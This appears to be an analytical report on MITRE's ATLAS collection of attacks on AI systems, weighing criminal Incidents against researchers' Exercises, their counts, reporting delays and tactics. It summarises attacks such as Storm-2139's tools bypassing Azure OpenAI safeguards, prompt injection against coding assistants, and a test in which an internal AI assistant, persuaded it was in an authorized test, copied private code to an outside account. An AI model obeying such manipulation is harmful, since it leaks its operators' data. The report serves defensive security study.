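The years follow MITRE's date field, which is sometimes late. For example, MITRE dates the LLMSmith study of software frameworks to February 2025 and the attack through expired domains to June 2024, although the papers on both first appeared in 2023. Counting them in 2023 would raise that year's total from 8 to 10. The row for 2026 is incomplete, since its latest case dates from 5 June.

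### How the collection grew

The first two totals below come from MITRE's release notes, *June 2021* (2021) and *October 2021* (2021). The number of Incidents at each date is based on the labels in release 2026.07.

| Date | Cases | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 13 | 4 | 31% |
| October 2021 | 15 | 4 | 27% |
| September 2025 | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| May 2026 | 57 | 17 | 30% |
| July 2026 | 68 | 18 | 26% |

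EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, still gives the total as 57. That matches the data file, where the 57th record was created at the end of March 2026 and the 58th at the end of June.

Incidents have always made up between a quarter and a third of the collection, but the collection has grown in bursts. The file has no records created between 30 October 2023 and 14 March 2025, more than 16 months in which many companies were building language models into their products. MITRE has added 35 of the 68 cases since November 2025. The rise in cases for 2024 and 2025 therefore partly reflects MITRE's pace of work.

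The catalog of methods also grew, from 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques in October 2021 to 66 and 46 in September 2025. EC-Council now gives 170 in all. MITRE (2026) has added a filter to the ATLAS website that sorts techniques by maturity, so defenders can find those graded Realized. A single Incident with ten steps could lead to ten techniques being graded Realized, so readers could not infer the number of attackers from the number of Realized techniques.

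### Three questions for the 18 Incidents

The label Incident covers a wide range of events, which three questions help to separate:

- Did the actor mean to do harm or make a gain, without permission?
- Did the attack deceive or corrupt a model? It did if the model gave an answer or decision that its operator had built it not to give, or if the attacker changed the model. Breaking into a computer that runs a model does not count.
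- Did the attack succeed, as far as anyone has documented?

Several Incidents would fail the second question regardless of the damage they did. Ray, for example, is free software that spreads AI work over many computers. It runs any job it receives without requiring a login, and its default settings can expose it to the internet. Researchers at the security company Oligo found that attackers had been exploiting exposed Ray systems for at least seven months. The attackers could use the victims' computing power and steal their data without fooling a model. The researchers estimated that the compromised machines were worth nearly a billion dollars, but this figure does not measure what the attackers earned. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, considers the missing login a design decision because it intends Ray for protected networks.

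In a case from 2024, criminals used stolen cloud credentials to run language models at the account holders' expense. They also built a relay that let other criminals use the models. Sysdig, the security company that discovered the attack, estimated the worst-case cost at 46,000 dollars a day for a single model.

A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 also used other people's accounts, with credentials it had collected from public sources. Its members built tools that bypassed the safeguards of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and their customers used the tools to make sexual images of celebrities without consent, among other things. Microsoft sued the group.

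The only Incident dated 2026 involves three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. According to MITRE, they sent Claude about 16 million queries through some 24,000 accounts and trained their own models on the answers. MITRE's only source is a report by Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with all three companies. The Berkeley researchers used the same basic method to copy three translation services, but MITRE classifies that case as an Exercise.

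In two espionage cases, the attackers used AI services. SesameOp, malware that gave intruders hidden access to a computer, received its commands through an OpenAI service. LAMEHUG, malware linked to the Russian state-backed group APT28, used a language model to write its commands.

| Incident | Harm or gain intended? | Model deceived or corrupted? | Success documented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Probably | Yes, at least into repeating abuse | Yes |
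| VirusTotal samples, 2020 | Unclear | Not shown | No |
| Shanghai tax fraud, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clearview AI, 2020 | No | No | Access only |
| ID.me, 2020 | Yes | Not the face matcher | Yes |
| PyTorch package, 2022 | Probably | No | Yes |
| Phishing pages, 2022 | Yes | One component | No |
| Exposed Ray systems, 2023 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stolen access to language models, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes |
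| ProKYC, 2024 | Yes | Only in the sellers' video | No |
| Storm-2139, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Damaged files on Hugging Face, 2025 | Probably | No | No known victim |
| SesameOp, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Skynet, 2025 | Unclear | No | No |
| LAMEHUG, 2025 | Yes | No | No known theft |
| Amazon Q, 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| Fake Postmark connector, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copying of Claude, 2026 | Yes, according to Anthropic | No | Answers obtained |

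### Seventeen cases or three

The broad total is 17, which counts every Incident except Clearview AI. It includes the VirusTotal samples and Skynet, although the motives behind both are unknown. Without those two, the total is 15.

The strict total counts only cases in which someone probably intended harm or gain, deceived or corrupted a model, and succeeded. Three cases qualify: Tay, the Shanghai tax fraud and Storm-2139.

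The other 14 cases do not qualify, for one of two reasons. In seven, nobody has documented a success: the VirusTotal samples, the phishing pages, ProKYC, the damaged files on Hugging Face, Skynet, LAMEHUG and Amazon Q. In the other seven, the attackers got what they wanted without clearly deceiving a model: ID.me, PyTorch, Ray, the stolen access to language models, SesameOp, Postmark and the copying of Claude.

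Even the strict total depends on judgment. Tay's users may have meant their attack as a prank, which is a weak form of harm. In the Storm-2139 case, MITRE does not specify whether the tools fooled the model or switched off settings around it. Excluding both cases could be justified, and would leave only the Shanghai case.

The ID.me case could be added to the strict count, because ID.me's system accepted forged licenses. MITRE cites a company document on how ID.me uses machine vision to check that documents are authentic. If software approved the forgeries, a model was deceived, and the strict total rises to four.

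### Clearview AI, an Incident without an adversary

Clearview AI, whose tool searches publicly available photographs for a matching face, kept its source code in a password-protected repository. In 2020, researchers at the security firm spiderSilk got into it because a misconfigured setting let anyone register an account.

According to MITRE, the repository contained credentials for Clearview's live systems, keys to cloud storage that held 70,000 video samples, copies of the company's apps, and Slack tokens. MITRE dates the case to 16 April 2020, the day TechCrunch published its article about the lapse, but intends only the month to be precise.

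MITRE reports no harm caused by the researchers and no gain to them. They did not attack Clearview's face recognition model. MITRE describes only a hypothetical attack on it, in which a bad actor with access to the training data could cause "an arbitrary misclassification".

That would have taken several more steps. The video samples would have to be training data, which MITRE assumes in its summary but does not show. The keys would have to let the intruder change the files as well as read them. Clearview would then have to train a new model on the altered files and deploy it. An intruder who wanted to hurt the company could more easily have copied the videos or used the credentials.

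The label Incident is still defensible. Nobody had set up the weakness as a test, and any stranger could have registered an account before spiderSilk did. Only Clearview's logs could show whether anyone had. The case is good evidence that a company holding sensitive face data left a system open to outsiders, but it is no evidence that a criminal got in.

MITRE classifies similar conduct differently in another case. Jamieson O'Reilly read owners' credentials through exposed ClawdBot control panels and ran commands on at least one system. MITRE labels his case an Exercise, although he went further than spiderSilk did in MITRE's account.

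In a 2023 case, also labeled an Exercise, a researcher known as threlfall_hax created accounts on Hugging Face in the names of real organizations. Their employees mistook the accounts for official ones and asked to join. The researcher then had full access to any models they uploaded and could have replaced them with malicious versions.

If finding a weakness in a stranger's live system counts as an Incident, these two cases qualify, and the totals become 20 Incidents and 48 Exercises. If the actor's purpose decides the label, Clearview should be an Exercise, and the totals become 17 Incidents and 51 Exercises. Neither change affects the broad total of 17, which depends on what the actor intended. MITRE also uses the terms inconsistently at times. For example, its summary of the MathGPT case, another Exercise, refers to "this incident".

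### Which attacks do Raff and colleagues call realistic?

Raff and colleagues approached the question of real adversaries from the other side, asking which kinds of attack a company should expect. They sorted attacks by type and by how much the attacker knows. The three types are poisoning, evasion and inversion, which means extracting information about a model or its training data and includes copying the model. The attacker has white-box, gray-box or black-box knowledge. That gives nine combinations, which they placed in four categories:

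- Realistic: the attack has a reasonable chance of success and a measurable effect, so a robust model would be an important defense.
- Unrealistic: the attack is impractical in most cases and unlikely unless the company has been negligent.
- Solvable: the attack could happen, but readily available techniques can stop it without a robust model.
- Impractical: the attack is possible, but the information it requires stands in the way.

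The grid underpins their advice against robust models for most companies, since many attacks are unlikely or have a better remedy outside machine learning.

These categories grade kinds of attack in general, while the ATLAS labels describe particular events, so an attack can be Realistic in this scheme even if no one has carried it out. Conversely, the negligence that Raff and colleagues treat as an exception did occur in the Clearview case.

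Most of the three cases in the strict total appear to be Solvable under this scheme. Securing the path between the camera and the server would have stopped the Shanghai fraudsters. Microsoft could have prevented the attack on Tay by removing the repeat command, if the usual explanation is right. Storm-2139 is harder to classify. Protecting the customers' credentials would have cut off the group's free access, but its tools might also have worked from a paid account.

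Raff and colleagues define the risk of an attack as its probability multiplied by its cost. They point out that an error caused by an attacker can cost far more than an ordinary one. If a bank's model approves a bad loan by accident, the bank may recover the money through the courts, but a fraudster who tricked the model may already have moved the money to a country that will not cooperate.

They also expect attackers to prefer public-facing models, such as fraud detectors, over models for internal use. The ATLAS cases fit this. The Shanghai and California prosecutions both concerned identity checks open to the public, and the disruption of an internal Azure service was Microsoft's own exercise. But this is weak support, because outsiders are least likely to hear about attacks on internal models.

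### How a case gets into ATLAS

MITRE can only count cases it learns about, usually because someone has published or submitted them. It added the case of the phishing pages with blurred logos in September 2025, almost three years after the paper about it appeared. According to MITRE, this was the only new case in that update and came from a user's submission. MITRE has since introduced new procedures to make submissions easier.

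Publishing suits some people better than others. Sorted by actor, the 50 Exercises break down as follows:

| Who carried out the Exercise | Cases |
|---|---|
| Security companies testing somebody else's product | 25 |
| Individual researchers and bloggers | 10 |
| Universities and research groups | 7 |
| Companies testing their own products or models | 6 |
| MITRE and the news site Cybernews | 2 |

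Half of the Exercises come from security companies, which benefit from showing that other products are weak. Five of the ten cases by individuals come from one blog, Embrace the Red, so one person's interest in chatbots can noticeably affect the mix of cases in the collection.

Companies also benefit from appearing in ATLAS. PromptArmor, which demonstrated the leak from Slack AI, has a page on its site, *MITRE Atlas*, that invites customers to see how ATLAS uses the firm's insights. Zenity carried out two of the Exercises and worked with MITRE on new techniques for attacks on AI agents. This isn't improper, and companies that study such attacks are the natural ones to ask. But a firm that publishes its findings and works with MITRE is more likely to appear in ATLAS than one that does neither.

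Security companies and incident responders reported nine of the 18 Incidents. Suppliers of the affected products or services reported six more, including Microsoft for Tay and Amazon for its coding assistant. A Ukrainian government team reported LAMEHUG, and Ant Group's security team reported the Shanghai fraud. No reporter is listed for the Clearview case.

No bank, hospital or other ordinary business is listed as the reporter of an attack on its own AI system. MITRE names National Australia Bank, Siemens, Standard Chartered and Verizon Business among the participants in the project's Secure AI work, but none of them is an actor or reporter in any of the 68 cases. They may have seen no attacks, or they may have preferred to help without describing their own losses.

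Some companies would not recognize an attack on their machine learning systems. Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 sample of 28 companies, of which only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models, and studies from 2021 and 2022 in which most practitioners were unfamiliar with such attacks. Awareness has probably improved since then.

### The delay between event and entry

Exercises can enter ATLAS quickly. In February 2026 MITRE added four cases about the assistant OpenClaw (formerly ClawdBot) 3 to 12 days after the dates it gives for them. Among Incidents with precise dates, the copying of Claude was added fastest, five weeks after Anthropic reported it.

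Most Incidents took much longer. The delay was five to seven months for five cases from mid-2025, including Skynet and Amazon Q, about a year and a half for the attacks on Ray and the Storm-2139 case, and three years for ID.me. The gap makes sense because a researcher can publish as soon as a demonstration works, while the victim of a crime first has to notice it, investigate, and decide to tell people.

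This delay affects the 2026 row most. More Incidents from the first half of the year will probably appear in later releases, so the single one listed so far does not show that attacks have declined.

The creation dates in MITRE's file are not fully reliable. The PyTorch record has a creation date of February 2022, ten months before the attack. The two cases that the release notes announced in October 2021 have the same creation date. The delays are therefore approximate, though an error of a few months would not change the pattern.

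### Real attacks that are missing

Other sources report real attacks that ATLAS leaves out. ATLAS includes the harmless OpenClaw skill that O'Reilly published in January 2026 as a demonstration, but not the attacks that VirusTotal found the next month. Attackers had disguised OpenClaw skills as ordinary automation tools and put backdoors and password stealers in them, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), which summarizes a report by the security company Mandiant.

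Mandiant also responded in March 2026 to supply chain attacks linked to a group known as UNC6780 or TeamPCP. The group stole credentials for AI services and proprietary AI data. According to Help Net Security, it also used prompt injection against AI coding assistants and security scanners built on language models. Prompt injection by real criminals is the hardest kind of attack to find among the Incidents, and release 2026.07 has no case about this campaign.

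Some Exercises are missing for the same reason. In one test for a client, Mandiant's testers persuaded an internal AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorized security test. The assistant then copied private code to an outside account the testers controlled. Security firms do much of their testing under contract and publish only selected examples.

Other attacks are too recent to appear in the July release. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks on exposed AI systems, including LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to language models. The attackers harvested credentials and mined cryptocurrency, much like an intruder on an unprotected Ray system. Microsoft published the article on 26 August 2026.

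*安全なAIモデルを使っても安心できない 攻撃者が狙う「AIの外側」* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, gives a rough count of attacks on AI. It draws on the OECD's AI incident monitor, which collects press reports, for the two years to August 2026. Of about 9,900 entries, it classifies some 240, or around 2 percent, as attacks on AI itself. ATLAS has nine Incidents from the same period.

The two numbers measure different things. The OECD has no category for attacks on AI, so the 240 depends on how one person sorted the entries. Only some of the 240 were confirmed exploitation with actual damage. The monitor includes possible harms as well as actual ones, and it misses anything the press did not report. Still, 240 is so much larger than nine that the ATLAS Incidents are probably a small selection of the known attacks.

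Neither source can include attacks that nobody noticed. @IT points out that a manipulated AI system may work as specified and report no error while giving the output an attacker wants. Such an attack goes unrecorded unless the person who receives the output realizes it is wrong.

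## What the collection shows about attacker behavior

MITRE breaks each ATLAS case into ordered steps, so readers can compare what criminals did with what researchers did. The clearest difference is that Exercises that fool a model usually stop once it gives a wrong answer, while in Incidents the attacker goes on to take money or passwords. There is much weaker evidence that researchers prepare attacks on a specific model more often than criminals do.

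### The sample

The counts below come from MITRE's data file and cover the first 37 cases by number, AML.CS0000 to AML.CS0036. These include 11 of the 18 Incidents and 26 of the 50 Exercises, with 270 steps in all. The counts leave out the other 31 cases, most of which concern language models and agents, so they do not describe the whole release.

A tactic or technique counts once per case, however many steps use it, and variants of a technique count as one technique. With only 11 Incidents, one case changes a percentage by about nine points.

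The number of steps also depends on how finely MITRE divided each case. In the Shanghai case, buying face photographs, obtaining the phones and animating the pictures are separate steps. In the case of the California man with the wigs, MITRE combines the stolen identities, the forged licenses and the face match into one step. The Shanghai fraud has eight steps and the California fraud has three, though both took a lot of preparation.

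### Tactics and techniques

Incidents have a median of 4 steps and range from 3 to 9, while Exercises have a median of 7.5 and range from 5 to 16. Researchers know everything they did and often add what an attacker could do next, whereas the account of a crime usually comes from someone who found traces of it. Even the longest Incident, ProKYC, describes how a buyer could use the tool. The step counts therefore don't show that criminals work more simply.

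| Tactic | Incidents (of 11) | Exercises (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | 10 (91%) | 16 (62%) |
| Impact | 8 (73%) | 20 (77%) |
| Resource Development | 6 (55%) | 20 (77%) |
| AI Model Access | 4 (36%) | 17 (65%) |
| AI Attack Staging | 4 (36%) | 15 (58%) |
| Reconnaissance | 3 (27%) | 14 (54%) |
| Defense Evasion | 3 (27%) | 9 (35%) |
| Collection | 3 (27%) | 2 (8%) |
| Exfiltration | 2 (18%) | 7 (27%) |
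| Execution | 1 (9%) | 11 (42%) |

Every Incident except Clearview AI includes a way into the victim's system. In that case the researchers registered an account, which MITRE files under Resource Development. The gap between Exercises and Incidents under Execution is mostly due to prompt injection, which appears in 8 of the 11 Exercises in that row and in none of the 11 Incidents.

| Technique | Incidents (of 11) | Exercises (of 26) |
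|---|---|---|
| Harm outside the AI system, such as lost money | 6 | 14 |
| Supply chain compromise | 5 | 6 |
| Evading a model | 4 | 12 |
| Using a product that contains a model | 4 | 8 |
| Obtaining a ready-made tool | 4 | 2 |
| Crafting adversarial data | 2 | 10 |
| Acquiring public models or data | 1 | 10 |
| Searching technical publications | 0 | 8 |
| Developing a tool | 0 | 7 |
| Training a proxy model | 0 | 6 |

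Researchers tended to build their tools, while attackers in the Incidents tended to obtain them. But the table shows zero Incidents for developing a tool partly because of where MITRE starts each account. For example, somebody must have written the malicious PyTorch package, but MITRE's account starts when it was uploaded. The supply chain row also covers more than its name suggests, because MITRE counts abusive tweets to Tay as a compromise of Tay's data supply.

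### The first step and the last

Fourteen of the 26 Exercises begin with reconnaissance, and eight of those begin with a search of technical publications. The 11 Incidents have no usual first step. Three begin with reconnaissance. In the Shanghai and ProKYC cases the attackers gathered personal details, and in the third they could scan the internet for exposed Ray systems. The other eight begin with four other tactics, two Incidents for each. Part of the difference comes from how the cases were recorded, because researchers, unlike criminals, cite the papers they read before an attack.

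The last step falls under Impact in about three-quarters of both Exercises and Incidents, but the goals within that tactic differ. Twelve Exercises include a step in which the attacker evades a model, and it is the last step in ten of them. Four Incidents include such a step, and in all four the evasion made some further gain possible. The Shanghai fraudsters issued invoices, the man in California collected benefits, a ProKYC buyer could exploit the new account, and phishers could go on collecting passwords.

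Five of the 11 Incidents end in financial harm. Only two Exercises do, the false bank details in Copilot and iProov's face swap, and the loss is hypothetical in both.

Defenders have more chances to stop an attack that continues after the model gives a wrong answer. If the attack ends there, the only defense is a better model. But when the attacker still has to withdraw 3.4 million dollars from cash machines, a bank or a benefits office may notice the fraud.

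### Do researchers prepare attacks on models more than criminals do?

AI Attack Staging, the tactic of preparing an attack on a particular model, appears in 15 of 26 Exercises (58 percent) and 4 of 11 Incidents (36 percent). The sample is too small to establish a real difference between the two groups. Randomly shuffling the Incident and Exercise labels among the 37 cases would produce four or fewer Incidents with this tactic about one time in five.

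The gap also depends on the age of the cases. The collection had 15 cases in October 2021, so it is natural to treat the 15 lowest-numbered cases as the older group.

| Cases | Incidents with AI Attack Staging | Exercises with AI Attack Staging |
|---|---|---|
| AML.CS0000 to AML.CS0014 | 1 of 4 | 11 of 11 |
| AML.CS0015 to AML.CS0036 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 15 |
| All 37 | 4 of 11 | 15 of 26 |

In the older group, the difference between Incidents and Exercises is large, and random shuffling would produce it less than one time in a hundred. In the newer group the difference is reversed, with 43 percent of Incidents and 27 percent of Exercises. The overall difference comes entirely from the early Exercises, in which researchers attacked malware filters, image classifiers and translators.

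Researchers then turned to language models, where the attacker often only types text and reads the reply. MITRE classifies writing a malicious prompt as Resource Development, although attackers may tailor a prompt to one model as carefully as they would an image. Four Exercises have a prompt-writing step but no staging step, so counting prompt writing as staging would raise the number of Exercises with a staging step to 19 of 26.

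MITRE also classifies similar work under different tactics in other cases. It counts making a deepfake as AI Attack Staging in the ProKYC and iProov cases, but in the Shanghai case it lists only the software that animated the photographs, under Resource Development. It classifies changing a model's weights as AI Attack Staging in the PoisonGPT case but as Persistence in the case of the unlocked registries. Treating Shanghai like ProKYC would raise the number of Incidents with AI Attack Staging to 5 of 11.

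None of the attackers in the four Incidents with a staging step trained a proxy model. In one, somebody ran ransomware through a public tool that rewrites code. In another, somebody hid malware in model files on Hugging Face, which isn't an attack on a model's judgment. In the third, phishers altered logos by hand, and in the fourth, ProKYC's software made documents and videos.

In this sample, all 11 early Exercises involve a proxy model or crafted adversarial data, the methods that seemed to separate researchers from criminals in 2021. None of the 15 later Exercises involves either. Academic work on adversarial inputs has continued, so the change is in which cases are added to ATLAS.

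### An earlier analysis of 89 scenarios

In *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) combined the 15 cases then in ATLAS with 60 from the AI Incident Database and 13 from the research literature. They wanted to know which tactics attackers use most, which parts of machine learning they target, and which threats ATLAS had missed. They give the total number of cases as 89, although these numbers add up to 88.

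They also examined 854 software repositories for known vulnerabilities. Nearly all were on GitHub, and nine came from a database of security advisories for Python packages.

Tidjon and Khomh found that convolutional neural networks, which are common in image recognition, were among the most targeted models. Attackers most often targeted the data collection, training, testing and inference phases. These phases cover most of a model's life, so the finding gives defenders little guidance on where to start.

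The paper calls all its scenarios "real-world ML attack scenarios" and describes what "threat actors" do. But if its 15 ATLAS cases were those in the October 2021 release, only four were Incidents, and one of those was the work of the researchers who found Clearview AI's open repository. In that case, the ATLAS data on which models are most targeted mainly reflects which models researchers chose to test. The 60 cases from the AI Incident Database, two-thirds of the total, could have a different mix of incidents and research tests.

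The study of repositories doesn't depend on who the attackers were. TensorFlow, a machine learning library, and OpenCV, an image processing library, were among the repositories with the most vulnerabilities. The most common vulnerabilities were denial of service, which makes a program stop responding, and buffer overflow, in which a program writes data past the space set aside for it. The dependencies behind the most severe vulnerabilities included pickle, the Python format in which somebody hid malware on Hugging Face about three years later. In that case, counting flaws in ordinary software was a better guide to a real attack than counting attacks on models.

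### Do real attackers compute their inputs?

In the paper with the phishing screenshots, Apruzzese and colleagues argued that real attackers rely on simple tricks instead of calculating adversarial inputs, mainly because the tricks take less effort. To calculate those inputs with gradients, an attacker needs the target model or a good copy, and the skill to turn the result into a working file or web page. A phisher who gets enough visitors by blurring a logo has no reason to do this extra work.

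None of the four Incidents with an evasion step involves an input calculated from a model's gradient. The attackers used an animation app and a virtual camera, wigs and forged licenses, logos blurred by phishers, and a commercial deepfake tool. Some researchers also chose simple methods. Of the ten Exercises with crafted adversarial data, MITRE classifies two as manual, including Skylight's attack on Cylance, which has the same technique number as the phishers' blurred logos.

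Four cases are very few, however. Even if half of all attackers who evade models computed their inputs, a random sample of four would include none of them one time in 16.

The more serious objection is that the cases are not a random draw, because skilled evasion may go unnoticed. Let q be the share of attackers who compute their inputs, c the chance that somebody discovers such an attack, and s the chance that somebody discovers a simple one. Among the attacks that become known, the share of computed ones is

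qc / (qc + (1 − q)s)

If half the attackers compute their inputs, and defenders discover 1 percent of those attacks and 50 percent of the simple ones, only about 2 percent of known attacks will have computed inputs. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The phishing study can't be used to estimate them because it left out the pages that the detector confidently allowed.

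Even if nobody notices the manipulated input, people can notice the result. Someone who loses their savings will complain to the bank however the thief fooled its software, and investigators who follow the money can then find out how he did it. In the two identity frauds that reached prosecutors, investigators found a hijacked camera in one and wigs in the other. If attacks with computed inputs were common in this kind of fraud, some of them should have come to light in the same way.

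This reply is convincing for theft but much weaker for intrusions. When a malware filter passes a bad file, the victim may discover the infection months later and have no reason to ask how the filter scored the file. If the intruder is a spy, the victim may never discover the infection.

The evidence so far shows that simple methods are enough for many crimes, and it is a reasonable guess that attackers don't compute gradients in the others either. A security company could test this guess by randomly sampling items its detector confidently allowed, checking which later proved malicious, and examining how those differed from ordinary attacks. This would take more work than searching the cases the detector was uncertain about, but it would include attacks that the detector confidently missed.

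The economic argument also depends on prices. ProKYC's customers don't need to know how a neural network generates a face, because the seller has built that knowledge into a product. Someone could package computed attacks in the same way. Anderson's prediction that attackers would turn to algorithmic methods could then come true even if few attackers were skilled.

### Motive, skill and ordinary crime

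The most common aim across all 18 Incidents is money or something a thief can turn into money. Where an Incident's steps fall outside the sample, this count relies on MITRE's summary. The aim is clear in at least six cases: both identity frauds, ProKYC, the phishing pages, the Ray systems and the stolen access to language models. SesameOp and LAMEHUG were tools for espionage. The intruder at Amazon wanted to delete files, and Tay's users probably wanted to amuse themselves.

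The ways in are familiar from crimes that have nothing to do with AI.

| Way in | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Malicious or altered files on a public site | VirusTotal, PyTorch, Hugging Face, Postmark |
| Stolen, forged or invented identities | Shanghai, ID.me, ProKYC |
| Misused credentials or access tokens | Stolen access to language models, Storm-2139, Amazon Q |
| Exposed or misconfigured systems | Clearview AI, Ray |
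| Phishing | Phishing pages, LAMEHUG |
| Use of a service open to customers or the public | Tay, Claude |
| Unclear | SesameOp, Skynet |

The theft of access to language models took skill in ordinary methods. The attackers needed to know cloud services well, but not how to fool a model. They entered through a 2021 flaw in Laravel, software for building websites, and found cloud credentials on the victims' systems. They used a public tool to find out which AI services each credential could reach. They also sent requests with a deliberately invalid setting, because the error message would show whether the account had permission to use the model. Before running any prompts, they checked whether the victim was recording them.

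The attack through the fake Postmark connector mainly required patience. The connector let AI agents send email through Postmark, a delivery service, and its author first published working, harmless versions under Postmark's name. After it had passed 1,000 downloads a week, the author released a version that blind-copied every email to the author's address. By contrast, whoever uploaded the malicious models to Hugging Face didn't even imitate a popular model to attract downloads.

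Several groups divided the work. According to MITRE, Storm-2139 had creators who developed the tools, providers who modified and supplied them, and users who made the images. The Shanghai fraudsters bought their photographs on a black market, and the attackers who stole model access set up a relay so they could sell it. The person who commits the final crime may therefore need very little skill, so a count of low-skilled attackers is weak evidence of how sophisticated their tools are.

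### The move toward AI software and agents

Seven of the 18 Incidents date from 2016 to 2022. In five of those (Tay, VirusTotal, the two identity frauds and the phishing pages), attackers targeted a model's decisions or training data. Of the 11 Incidents since 2023, only ProKYC and Skynet were meant to make a model misclassify something it was checking. The other nine concern model files, AI services, coding assistants and the software that connects them.

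In five of those nine cases, the attackers needed the AI service to keep working. SesameOp's operators used it to pass messages, and the attackers in the other four (the stolen access to language models, Storm-2139, LAMEHUG and the copying of Claude) wanted a model's output. Storm-2139's tools also bypassed safeguards, so a more robust model might have hindered that group. The rest of these attacks, as MITRE describes them, did not depend on fooling a model.

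MITRE has changed its catalog in the same direction. Four of the 16 tactics date from October 2023 or later: Privilege Escalation, Credential Access, Command and Control, and Lateral Movement. All four have counterparts in ATT&CK and describe how an intruder behaves inside a network. The October 2025 definition of Lateral Movement describes AI agents as valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

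Some of the shift reflects what MITRE was looking for, since an editor who adds a category will look for cases that fit it. Companies also built few agents before 2023, so there was little to attack. The trend is believable because companies installed a great deal of new AI software in these years, but nine cases can't show how fast attackers followed.

Other reports from 2025 and 2026 mostly support the picture of ordinary crime around AI systems. Microsoft's August 2026 account of attacks on exposed AI systems matches the Ray case. According to MITRE, researchers in that case found cryptocurrency miners and access keys for OpenAI, Hugging Face and the payment company Stripe. The Ukrainian government's report on LAMEHUG describes a phishing email from a compromised government account, with malware disguised as a PDF. But ATLAS based cases on that report and on Anthropic's account of the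 copying of Claude, so their agreement with ATLAS is not independent confirmation.

MITRE's October 2026 update to ATT&CK adds techniques that target AI, techniques that use it, and a campaign record on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. ATT&CK doesn't accept methods known only from laboratories, so the inclusion of these techniques is better evidence that real intruders use them than an ATLAS Exercise would be.

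The main disagreement is about prompt injection. No ATLAS Incident shows a criminal using it successfully. If Mandiant is right that a group used it in the supply chain attacks of 2026, its absence from the successful Incidents is already misleading about what criminals do, and even less reliable for predicting what they will do next.
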